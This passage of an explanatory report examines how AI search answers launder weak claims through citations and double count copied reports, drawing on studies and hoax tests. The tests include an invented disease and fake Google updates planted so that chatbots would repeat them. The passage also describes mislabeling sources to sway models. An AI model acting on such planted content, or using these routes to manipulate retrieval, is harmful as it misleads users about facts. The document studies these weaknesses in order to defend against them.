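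The best evidence of something like this error comes from shopping, hotel and literature searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the live web and pick results that met a user's requirements. They then examined pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model picked only one of them. When the worse result came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically picked the worse one 68% of the time. The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral. The models' avoidance of some sites contributed more to these mistakes than their preference for others.

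A shopper may reasonably accept a slightly worse match from a better shop. But Song and colleagues also showed that models can learn to rely on a shop's record instead of comparing the products. They trained three small models on pairs of products in which one invented shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop's product in 70% to 75% of pairs where both products were equally good.

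Models can also rate a claim lower because of something unrelated to its source's reliability, such as nationality. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed with one another when the statements had no named author, but all four agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a Chinese person.

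### Can a web address have the same effect?

In most of these experiments, the prompt explicitly identified the source. A deployed search product may identify it only by a web address and page title, as in search results from Anthropic's API, though the model may receive more information than developers see.

A web address alone can have much of the effect of a source's name. Song and colleagues hid all addresses and site names from the search results, then restored them in two steps. Showing both raised the models' preference for the sites they favoured by about 6 points and lowered it for the others by about 6 points. In nine of the eleven models in this comparison, the address accounted for over 80% of the change.

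Models can also judge a website's authority from its domain name. In Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), *AuthorityBench*, five open models ranked websites fairly well this way, and adding text from the pages usually made the rankings worse. Filtering search results by the models' authority ratings also improved their answers to 120 yes-or-no questions. However, "authority" in the rankings meant PageRank, a measure of how many important sites link to a site, and a site can be popular without being accurate.

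These studies don't measure how often a commercial search product gets a disputed fact wrong because of a source's name. Schuster and colleagues tested factual conflicts, but they used invented facts in tables and made the models choose an answer without step-by-step reasoning. When they let the models decline to answer, most still rarely declined, though a few declined about half the time. Song and colleagues used real search results, but they measured how well items met requests, not whether claims were true. In a real product, the search may also fail to return the trial that contradicts the hospital.

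Products can also look for further evidence, which most of these experiments did not allow. When Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool for checking the colour codes, the model used it every time and adopted none of the 96 false codes. That tool always returned the right answer, though, whereas a second web search about the stroke drug might return another copy of the hospital's press release.

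## How citation laundering works

In citation laundering, a weak or invented claim gains apparent authority by passing through citations that hide its origin. For example, a second copy of a hospital's press release can look like confirmation if the page it appears on doesn't show where the claim came from. The name comes from money laundering, in which criminals move cash through respectable businesses to hide how they got it.

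Writers use "laundering" in more than one sense. In Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source*, the consultant Pedro Dias accuses AI search products of laundering made-up web content as fact. For him, this happens in one step, when the product turns a web page into an answer. Writers on propaganda often mean a deliberate act, such as planting a story in an obscure outlet so that better-known ones will pick it up. The definition above covers both senses and also includes accidental laundering.

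Repeating a claim isn't laundering if readers can see whose claim it was. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* is mostly second-hand, but it credits the journal *Nature* or a podcast for most of its details, so a reader who doubts a detail knows where to check it.

Citation laundering commonly happens in three ways: a more reputable outlet repeats a weak claim, an invented reference gets into real papers, or an AI-written page becomes a source for later AI answers. In each case, the source seems to deserve a better reliability letter at every step, but nobody adds any evidence, so the claim's credibility number shouldn't improve.

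### A stronger outlet repeats a weak claim

The stroke drug takes this route. Suppose that an officer grades each step using only what a reader of that page can see:

1. A research team that the officer has never heard of publishes the small study. The grade is F3.
2. The team's university issues a press release. The university is fairly reliable, so the grade is C3.
3. The hospital copies the press release: B3.
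4. A government health website repeats the claim and links only to the hospital: A3.

An AI answer then cites the government website. The claim's rating has gone from F3 to A3, although no more patients have been treated. A reader who expects the letter and number to match may even assume the rating is A1.

The later steps can add support for a claim. If the hospital's doctors had read the study and looked for others like it, their page would add a judgement that the press release lacked, and that might justify a better number. But a page that doctors checked looks the same as one that a web editor pasted in.

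### An invented reference enters real papers

Academic papers list their sources by author, title and journal, and few readers look up every entry. An AI tool can make up an entry that looks right. If one author copies it without trying to open the work, another may copy it from the first, and then two real papers cite a work that nobody wrote. Google Scholar creates entries for some works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can acquire a citation count. Its apparent source grade might then rise from F to B, even though the study does not exist.

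Almira Osmanović Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created the best-known recent case by inventing a disease, bixonimania, rather than just a reference. (SEE Check, a fact-checking network in south-eastern Europe, spells it "Bixonomania" in its interview with her.) As she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she wanted to show her students how a language model could turn a loose mention of a condition into a full-blown disease.

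In early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine, her team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer-reviewed. One preprint, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Bixonimania*, appeared on 6 May and describes a trial in which blue light turned people's eyelids pink. The lead author doesn't exist, and his name translates roughly as "lying loser". The preprint lists its funder as the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery" and its participants as "fifty made-up individuals". Three of its nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published anything about the disease.

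Press accounts mention an even blunter clue, the sentence "This entire paper is made up". That sentence isn't in *Bixonimania*, so it presumably comes from the other preprint. Its absence matters a little, because *Bixonimania* is the preprint that real doctors went on to cite. Its abstract, which is all many readers look at, refers to "fifty participants" without saying they are made up. A specialist could still have caught the hoax from the abstract, which gives blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, roughly green to red, and mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

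In November 2024, three dermatologists at a medical institute in Haryana, India, published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. In the version first published, they called bixonimania an "emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited the hoax preprint. They also wrote that research on the mechanism was "underway", which slightly strengthened the preprint's claim that such research was "warranted".

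The invented disease also appeared alongside real data. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, and those with mild ones averaged 3.1. This association doesn't show that blue light causes dark circles, let alone that a separate disease exists, but it makes the invented disease seem to fit the data. The journal, *Cureus*, is peer-reviewed, and the US National Institutes of Health keeps a copy of the article in its online archive of research papers, though inclusion there isn't an endorsement. The article would fully support an AI answer that cited it for bixonimania, and it is a suitable type of source, so the answer would probably score 5 out of 5 on both measures in the audit by Seo and colleagues.

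AI systems were already describing bixonimania before any of this. Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. These answers can't have come from the preprint that the dermatologists cited, which came out in May. Some of the questions were also leading because they named the disease. When Osmanović Thunström described only symptoms, the first suggestions were conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

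She designed the hoax to enter training data through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. But the chatbots repeated it so soon after the blog posts appeared that live web search is at least as likely an explanation, especially for Copilot, which uses Microsoft's search engine.

Two more links in this chain are guesses. Osmanović Thunström told SEE Check that the dermatologists "probably" asked an AI tool for rare conditions, then checked that the reference looked legitimate without reading it. That would explain the mistake, but they could have made the same one after an ordinary web search. She also told Scientific American that the article made language models treat the disease as more real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it, but she gave no comparison of AI answers from before and after the article.

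The table roughly grades the steps, using letters that a hurried reader might assign and numbers that the evidence supports.

| Step | Source | Claim | What is known about this link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts, early 2024 | F | 6 | The team wrote them |
| Chatbot answers, April 2024 | C | 6 | The answers are on record, but not which pages they came from |
| Preprint, May 2024 | C | 5 | The text is on record |
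| Article by Banchhor and colleagues, November 2024 | B | 5 | It cites the preprint; how its authors found the preprint is a guess |
| Copy of the article in a US government archive | A | 5 | The copy is on record |
| Later chatbot answers | A | 5 | The article's effect on them is a guess |

The credibility rating starts at 6 because a reader had nothing to compare the blog posts with. It changes to 5 with the preprint because anyone who read the methods section would have learned that the patients were made up. So the source appeared more reliable while the case for the disease, if anything, got weaker.

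The preprint server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic and colleagues on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it, because of "fabricated and non-authentic content". As with the fabrication notice about the Iraqi defector, the warning is attached to one document, but the claim remains in others. Somebody who reads only the dermatologists' article as first published won't see the warning.

It's harder to establish how often invented references reach print without a hoaxer's help. Osmanović Thunström has seen many reports of fake references in academic papers and believes their number is growing exponentially, but she offered no count. Counts of invented references in AI answers wouldn't show how often they reach print either, because authors and reviewers presumably catch some before publication.

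### AI answers that become sources for AI answers

Long before chatbots, Wikipedia articles sometimes cited sources that had taken their claims from Wikipedia. In 2008 an American student invented the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to the animal's Wikipedia article. British newspapers repeated the name, and the article later cited one of them as evidence. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in 2011. It depended on people reading Wikipedia and writing something based on it, but AI can automate both steps.

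In September 2025, Lily Ray, who works in search engine optimisation (SEO, or getting websites to rank higher in search results), asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the latest news in her field. Ray recalls in *The AI Slop Loop* that it described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" from Google that rewarded "deeper expertise" and "completion of the user journey". A core update is a broad change to how Google ranks pages, and it can cause businesses to gain or lose much of their traffic.

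Ray knew at once that something was wrong, because Google hadn't named its core updates in years, it already had a search feature called "Perspectives", and a real update would have filled her inbox. Perplexity cited two posts on marketing agencies' blogs, and she judged both to be AI-written. She complained about them on X on 26 September, in a post that Stan Ventures, a marketing company, reproduces. As of December 2025, Google's public record of ranking changes supported her. It listed core updates in March and June 2025 and a spam update in August, but nothing in September.

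More sources on the update still appeared. A blog post from that month, *Google's September 2025 Algorithm Update Destroyed Traditional SEO Overnight* (2025), describes marketing teams waking up on 13 September to find their work obsolete, and credits the update with "three core pillars". On 26 November, two months after Ray's complaint, Yhuel (2025) named three pillars in *Google's September 2025 Update*, on the blog of Publisher Collective, a company that works with online publishers: Expertise Depth, User Journey Completion and Fresh Perspective Value. *Google September Core Update*, from another marketing firm, LeadAdvisors, has an infographic with the same three names.

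Two companies are unlikely to have invented the same three names separately, so these pages probably share an origin. The first two names also resemble the phrases in Perplexity's answer. But the pages don't show who copied whom, or whether a person or a program did the copying. There is also no evidence that Perplexity cited one of these three pages, since Ray didn't name the blogs. Yhuel mentions consulting experts on the company's own team and advises publishers to check the facts in AI drafts, but she doesn't point to any announcement from Google, which would be the obvious origin for a claim about what Google has done.

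In this case too, the reliability letter improves while the credibility number doesn't. An unknown agency's blog is an F. An answer from a well-known search engine with two citations looks better, and a company that advises publishers might get a C or even a B. The claim is still a 6 for a reader who knows nothing about it, and a 5 for anyone who checks Google's list.

Ray's "working theory" of the spread is that an AI-written article includes a made-up detail, automated publishing sites copy it, other sites copy them, and search-based AI systems treat the number of pages repeating it as proof. She directly observed Perplexity's answer, the two posts it cited, and later answers from ChatGPT and Google that still described the update as real when she published her article. PPC Land's *The AI Slop Loop* dates her article to April 2026. When she questioned one model further, it seemed to have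 information that the update didn't exist.

At least one step of the theory, from AI error to published page, has support beyond this case. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the marketing company NP Digital, 36.5% of marketers admitted that incorrect AI-generated content had already gone public.

Ray's later test suggests that the copying may not be necessary. In January 2026 she published an AI-written article on her blog about another core update that never happened, adding that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, the answers at the top of its search results, were repeating the story. They connected the pizza to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but warned that it didn't match Google's official communications. Ray's blog was the only source. She deleted the article after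 automated feeds and copying sites began to spread it.

Her blog has a good reputation in the SEO business, so Google's system may have had some reason to trust it. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain ran a similar test on his personal website, which had few visitors, by declaring himself the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Google's products and ChatGPT also repeated the claim within a day, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Google responded that hardly anyone would search for such a thing, and that answers get worse where little reliable information exists. This is partly fair, but there is never any reliable information about a made-up event at first.

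These tests also show how quickly the loop can repeat. False text in training data has no effect until a developer trains a new model on it. Dias points out in Search Engine Journal that a search-based system needs no retraining, so a false page can reach readers as soon as the search engine indexes it.

Ray's story has since been garbled. In *I watched an SEO fake a Google update*, Bernstein (2026) writes that Ray invented the September update and planted it in a handful of AI-written posts, and that AI Overviews and Perplexity cited it within 24 hours. This account merges the update Ray discovered in September with the one she invented in January. Bernstein gives the title of Ray's article, so a reader can look it up and find the mistake. Someone who gets the story from an AI answer that cites only Bernstein would have to trace it back one more step.

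Tracing a claim back through its citations often fails at the first step, because the cited page doesn't fully support the claim. *The New York Times* commissioned the AI company Oumi to analyse AI Overviews, and Search Engine Journal summarises the results. With the Gemini 3 model, AI Overviews answered 91% of a set of factual questions correctly, but the linked pages didn't fully support 56% of those correct answers. With the older Gemini 2, the figure was 37%. AI-written reference works can have the same problem. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its Grok model, stated that the singer Feist's father died in 2021 and cited an article from 2017.

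### How many of the cited pages are AI-written?

For this loop to matter much, AI search engines have to cite AI-written pages regularly. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, a study from May 2026, measured how often they do. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 26,266 different cited pages. They could extract text from 19,154 of them. An AI detector called Pangram classified 3,056 of those, or 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-written. (Their paper also gives the share as "one in five" at one point, which doesn't match their own count.)

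Pangram is a model trained on large numbers of human and AI texts to tell them apart. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 new AI texts, it classified all 400 correctly. They also tested it on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. Assuming that all 105 were AI-written, it missed 31% of them. The researchers therefore treat 16% as a lower bound.

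That is reasonable for the pages they could read. A perfect score on 200 human texts still allows for an error rate of one or two per cent, but such errors would explain only a small part of the 16%. The unread pages are a bigger uncertainty, because many were PDFs, images or videos. If none of them contained AI-written text, the AI-written share of all cited pages would be about 12%. The researchers also checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement that AI had helped write them, and found none.

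AI-written pages made up more than a quarter of Copilot's citations, the highest share, and 7% of ChatGPT's, the lowest. Health had the highest share of any subject, at 16%. More than a quarter of the websites had at least one AI-written page, and two-thirds of those had exactly one, so a blocklist of known sites would miss most of them.

The pages may still be accurate. Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check, and they stress that AI-written text isn't necessarily low quality. A doctor may use a model to turn correct notes into readable English, and a detector will flag the result. People also write false pages without AI. For someone grading a claim, AI authorship mainly makes it harder to trace where the claim came from. A model can write a confident sentence about a Google update whether it found the update in an announcement, took it from another blog or made it up, and the page may not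 show which.

The type of website doesn't settle the question either. Some of the flagged pages were on government sites, mostly in the National Institutes of Health's archive of research papers, which the researchers count as a government source. The same archive holds the dermatologists' article on dark circles.

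## What repeated reports are worth and how language models count them

Three pages that copied one press release about the stroke drug are worth as much as one page, while reports of three separate trials are worth three. Many real cases lie in between. Suppose a newspaper reporter read the small study and questioned its lead researcher, while a hospital doctor reanalysed its data. Each could have caught a mistake that the other missed, but both would repeat any error caused by bad luck in the choice of patients. Their reports are together worth more than one independent report but less than two, and statisticians have a formula for calculating how much.

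### The value of one more report

Suppose several statisticians estimate how much the drug lowers the risk of stroke, all using data from the same trial. Part of each one's error comes from the trial and the rest from the statistician's own choices. The correlation ρ is the trial's share of the error, measured as variance (the average squared error). It is 0 if the errors have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large on average, then *k* estimates are worth this many independent ones:

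*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance by *n*, while averaging *k* correlated estimates multiplies it by [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] ÷ *k*. Setting the two results equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

| Correlation ρ | 3 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
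| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

However many reports there are, they are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Adding statisticians averages out their individual mistakes but can't remove an error in the data they all used. At a correlation of 0.6, a hundred reanalyses of one trial are worth less than two independent trials.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, showed that a program becomes overconfident when it ignores the correlation. (In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant pretending to be many.) In more than 20,000 calls, he had a language model write reports on made-up documents and extract estimates from them. A program then combined the estimates as if they were independent and gave a range for the true value. With one report on a document, 94% of the ranges contained the true value. With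 32 reports on the same document, only 26% did, because the program kept narrowing the range without new evidence.

### Three reports that are each right 65% of the time

Most claims in AI answers are true or false, so the arithmetic is slightly different. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the effect of reports that are each right 65% of the time. If a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, one report in its favour raises that to 65%. Under Bayes' rule, each further independent report multiplies the odds by 65/35, or about 1.86, so three agreeing reports justify odds of 6.4 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

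To model dependence, Shao and colleagues assumed that all three reports pass on one source's finding and sometimes garble it. They varied how often the source is right and how often a report garbles its finding, but kept each report right 65% of the time. The dependence in the table is the correlation between one report being right and another being right.

| Dependence | Source is right | Report garbles the finding | Worth of three agreeing reports | Justified probability |
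|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 65% | 0% | 1 | 65% |

At a dependence of 0.3, three agreeing reports leave little doubt about what the source found, but the source is wrong a quarter of the time, so more agreeing reports can't raise the probability that the claim is true above 75%. At 0.6, three reports already reach the maximum of 69%.

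The values for 0.3 and 0.6 are slightly lower than the bell-curve formula would give (1.88 and 1.36), so that formula is only a rough guide for true-or-false claims. Treating copies as independent is a much bigger mistake. Ten copies of one report justify 65% confidence, but multiplying the odds as if they were ten independent reports gives 99.8%.

In practice, people rarely know how dependent their reports are. Engineers have the same problem when they merge position estimates from several sensors that may share errors. In 1997, Julier and Uhlmann published a cautious rule for merging such estimates, called covariance intersection. It takes a weighted average of the estimates' precisions instead of adding them, so merging an estimate with a copy of itself leaves the precision unchanged. Whatever the correlation, the result never overstates the precision as long as the original estimates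 didn't. However, the rule wastes information when the estimates are independent.

### How common are copies?

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies. A program split the start of each article into overlapping runs of five words and linked two articles from different outlets if they shared roughly 60% of their runs. It found a near-copy for 18.9% of the articles.

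The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only 28% of the archive and would have missed many articles' copies. Of 150 linked pairs that the researchers examined, 27 were falsely linked because they shared only standard text, such as a paywall notice. But when the researchers removed such text and ran the search again, nearly all the remaining links in the examined pairs were real, and the share was still 18.9%.

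Of the 123 real copies among those pairs, 52 came from news agencies such as Reuters, 40 from newspapers with the same owner and 22 from licensed content. Only 8 came from press releases, but the program may have missed others because it detects reprints and newspapers often rewrite press releases. Metales and colleagues mention a 2008 study by Lewis and others, in which most of the articles in British national newspapers relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or publicity material.

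### Three copies of a made-up claim

Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They gave four models 80 false statements about invented people, such as a wrong city of birth, and asked whether each was true. Each statement appeared in one or more short reports from invented news outlets. The table shows how often the models accepted the false statements.

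| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

A model cannot verify where an invented person was born, and the four models accepted true statements about such people roughly as often as false ones. The rates for a single report therefore mostly show how readily a model accepts a claim. The evidence of double counting is the increase in acceptance from one report to three copies of it, which should be zero. The increase was very large for the two small models, Llama and phi4, and small enough to be chance for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every statement after one report, so its rate had little room to rise.

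Oddly, Llama and phi4 accepted fewer statements with ten copies than with three. Some of phi4's answers ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but excluding them only raises its acceptance rate from 50% to 61%.

The number of outlets mattered too. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the statements and phi4 accepted 62%. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, repeating the text had much more effect than the number of people it came from. Attributing the three copies to Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC didn't make them more persuasive, and phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer statements than with invented outlets. This is reasonable, since three rival newsrooms are unlikely to write the same sentences independently.

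Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a similar weakness with real web pages. He collected 15,058 documents on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. For a sample of 200 questions, he gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer. The documents were either different web pages or paraphrases of a single page. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer for 64% of the questions with different pages and for 76% with paraphrases. The other three models also changed their answers more often with paraphrases.

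Different pages had more effect than paraphrases when a model saw only one or two documents, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Repetition had less effect when the model had already seen a page on each side of the question. The comparison is imperfect because a language model wrote the paraphrases and some models favour machine-written text. Naphade also didn't check whether the different pages had different origins.

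### Do newer models count origins?

All of these models are small or at least a year old. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested some newer ones on 300 fictional disputes, such as disagreements over where an object is. The prompts made clear who had observed what and who had only passed it on. The researchers added to the evidence in three steps and measured how many percentage points each step moved the models' choices.

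| Model | Repeating a report | Having another person pass it on | Giving that person a separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

All five models responded most to a separate observation, as they should. GPT-5.4 came closest to ignoring mere repetition, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave it some weight. Repetition moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 23 points in the opposite direction, apparently away from the repeated answer, even though repeating a report doesn't make it less likely to be true. Kawada and Kellis also found signs that most models are at least somewhat sensitive to whether sources depend on one another.

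These results are encouraging, but web pages rarely explain who observed what. The models were also inconsistent. In another set of scenarios from the same study, GPT-6 Sol treated two reports almost the same (a difference of 0.7 points) whether they had separate origins or the same one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models that can tell which source has the better record use that information when making choices. Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the better of two sources 99.5% of the time, but its choices never changed when the researchers swapped the two records. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source and changed its choice whenever the records were swapped.

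### Recognising one trial in two papers

Medical papers show the same gap between identifying repeated reports and using them. A clinical trial often produces several papers, first on the main results and later on side effects or particular groups of patients. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, instructs reviewers to link all the reports of a study and keep the useful details from each.

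In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do something similar. One of the claims they used was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. They gave GPT-5.5 the main paper from a trial called STRIVE, a later analysis of STRIVE, and a paper from another trial, ARISE. When asked which of the last two came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 chose the ARISE paper in all ten attempts.

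In a separate conversation, GPT-5.5 received the main STRIVE paper and the later STRIVE analysis and had to assess the evidence as a whole. It marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The results were the same for an asthma drug and a type of kidney treatment. The model did recognise exact repeats of a paper, so it was not just counting documents.

The test was small, with three medical claims and repeated runs of the same prompts. Because the conversations were separate, GPT-5.5 did not have its own correct answer in context when it assessed the evidence, so it would be unfair to say it ignored that answer. The model can work out the lineage when asked but doesn't do so unprompted, and people who use AI to summarise medical research will seldom ask.

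On two further claims, GPT-5.5 wrongly credited the same-trial paper in four of five attempts. It never made this mistake when Krishna and colleagues supplied study identifiers and told it to combine evidence by trial, and it still credited an independent trial every time. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the mistake in every attempt with or without the instruction.

### Labels that work too well

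Metales and colleagues tried a simpler label, a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Llama and phi4 accepted about as many false statements as before, but Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76% of them to accepting none.

That is an overcorrection, because three reprints of one story are still one report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted 64% of the statements based on a single report. With the note, it also rejected every true statement about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim instead of a correction to the number of sources. The forced choice between true and false makes this look worse than it is. When the researchers also allowed "unsure", the model sensibly chose it for every statement with the note. It chose "unsure" 89% of the time for a single report without the note.

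A table that listed each report's outlet and original source, without any instruction, had almost the same effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro as the note did. The table worked better than the note for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but neither affected phi4.

A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise any model's acceptance, but a note that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 100% to 36%. So someone could discredit a true story by mislabeling independent confirmations as copies.

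### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model ignores labels, developers can remove the copies from its input. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that keeps learning from the news, in which a judge model reads the reports of each claim and decides whether a second model should learn it. They compared showing the judge every report with showing it only the earliest report from each group of linked copies. Showing one per group reduced the share of copied lies that the judge accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average, presumably because repetition had made the judges more likely to accept those too.

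Simple counting rules did much worse. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports accepted every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims. A rule that required two separate groups of copies accepted 57% of the copied lies. The detector missed 8% of lightly edited copies, and each missed copy looked like a new source. With ten copies, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, so a liar benefits from sending more copies.

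Three language models each rewrote 200 articles, and the detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals. To catch these, the researchers compared names, dates, numbers and quotations. An independent reporter will usually find another witness or another figure, while a rewrite mostly keeps the old ones. Their test flags the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details are new. It caught 81% to 90% of the rewrites by Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 91% of those by phi4, and it wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

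They then inserted the claims into real news articles and ran both detectors on the articles. The table shows how often phi4, as the judge, accepted false claims.

| How the lie spread | All reports shown | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Reworded copies | 67% | 14% |
| Reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two sources that agreed to lie | 62% | 61% |

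The figure for reprints looks better than it should because the researchers had used the same detector to find those groups of articles. Performance on true claims fell by 2.4 points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama, which had depended more on repetition.

Comparing names and numbers caught only 17% of the pairs in which human journalists had worked from the same agency story or press release, because journalists add details of their own. No method for finding copies will help against sources that are wrong without copying each other, such as the men who seemed to confirm Curveball.

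### Why the text isn't enough

Better text comparison can't fully solve the problem. Two reporters who watch the same vote may both write that the motion passed by 52 votes to 48, while two rewrites of one press release may share no sentences. Bara proved more generally that a program that sees only the reports must sometimes be wrong, because the same set of reports can come from copying or from separate observation, and the two cases justify different conclusions.

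He also measured this with a program that groups similar reports. Changing how the reports were written changed the number of groups the program found by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of real origins changed that number by only 0.04.

Shared mistakes are a better clue to copying. Sites that are right about a fact will usually agree anyway, but there are many ways to be wrong, so two sites that make the same mistake have probably copied it from each other or from a third site. *SLiMFast* (2015), a system for combining conflicting data from many sources, can use this idea. On a collection of news sites, it picked out likely copiers that covered the same region or subject. However, the method needs a way to tell which statements are mistakes, and sites that cover the same region might also share an error because they talked to the same official. Metales and colleagues suggest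 adding other signs that journalists use, such as agency credits, ownership and time of publication.

AI systems can make the same errors even when they don't draw on the same page. When Bara had the same model extract an estimate from one document repeatedly, the errors had a correlation of about 0.72. By the formula above, no number of repeats would reduce those errors more than 1.4 independent attempts would. Using a different company's model may help less than expected. Shao and colleagues cite 2025 research by Kim, Garg and others, which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differ.

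### When counting each source once is a mistake

The obvious remedy for double counting is to tell a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 problems with exact answers. In each problem, two independent sources gave three reports each, and the prompt stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were. Four models answered every problem with and without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source.

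Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost always within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact answer without the instruction. When it was added, they followed it perfectly and their answers got worse, most of all when reports from the same source erred independently.

Suppose the claim had a 50% chance of being true beforehand and all six reports agree. If their errors are independent, the reports should raise that probability to 98%, but counting one report per source raises it only to 78%. Across all problems of this kind, the instruction raised the two models' average squared error by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

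If each source's reports are copies, 78% is correct, and counting all six reports gives 98%, which is too high. Over-counting and over-discounting are equally large errors here, and an instruction to count each source once guards only against over-counting. For example, treating the later STRIVE analysis as a second trial overstates the evidence, but discarding it loses whatever it adds about the patients.

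The instruction did help Claude Haiku 5.5, which over-counted. At full dependence, Haiku treated three agreeing copies as worth 2.9 reports, and the instruction nearly eliminated its error. When the reports were independent, the same instruction made Haiku's answers worse. The fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, often just repeated the starting probability. It followed the instruction poorly but still improved a little when the reports were independent, because the instruction made it repeat the starting probability less often.

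A milder note explained that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both kinds of error. It did almost no harm to any of the four, but it didn't help much either. If a developer must use a fixed rule, taking the majority view of each source's reports does less than half as much harm as keeping only the earliest when the reports are independent, and does no harm when they are copies.

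The two strongest models can do the arithmetic when given the numbers, as their near-perfect answers show. But search results don't come with a figure for dependence. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words instead of giving exact figures, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 when given the figures. Some of the decline was unavoidable because the models had less information.

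Shao and colleagues also describe two related projects. *Copies or Sources?*, by Gao, Li and others, found that statements about sources could slightly weaken the effect of documents that weren't copies, by up to about three percentage points from an even chance. *Consensus Is Not Evidence*, an anonymous conference submission, uses a program outside the model to do the weighing, and that program accounts for how much the retrieved documents overlap.

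### People double count too

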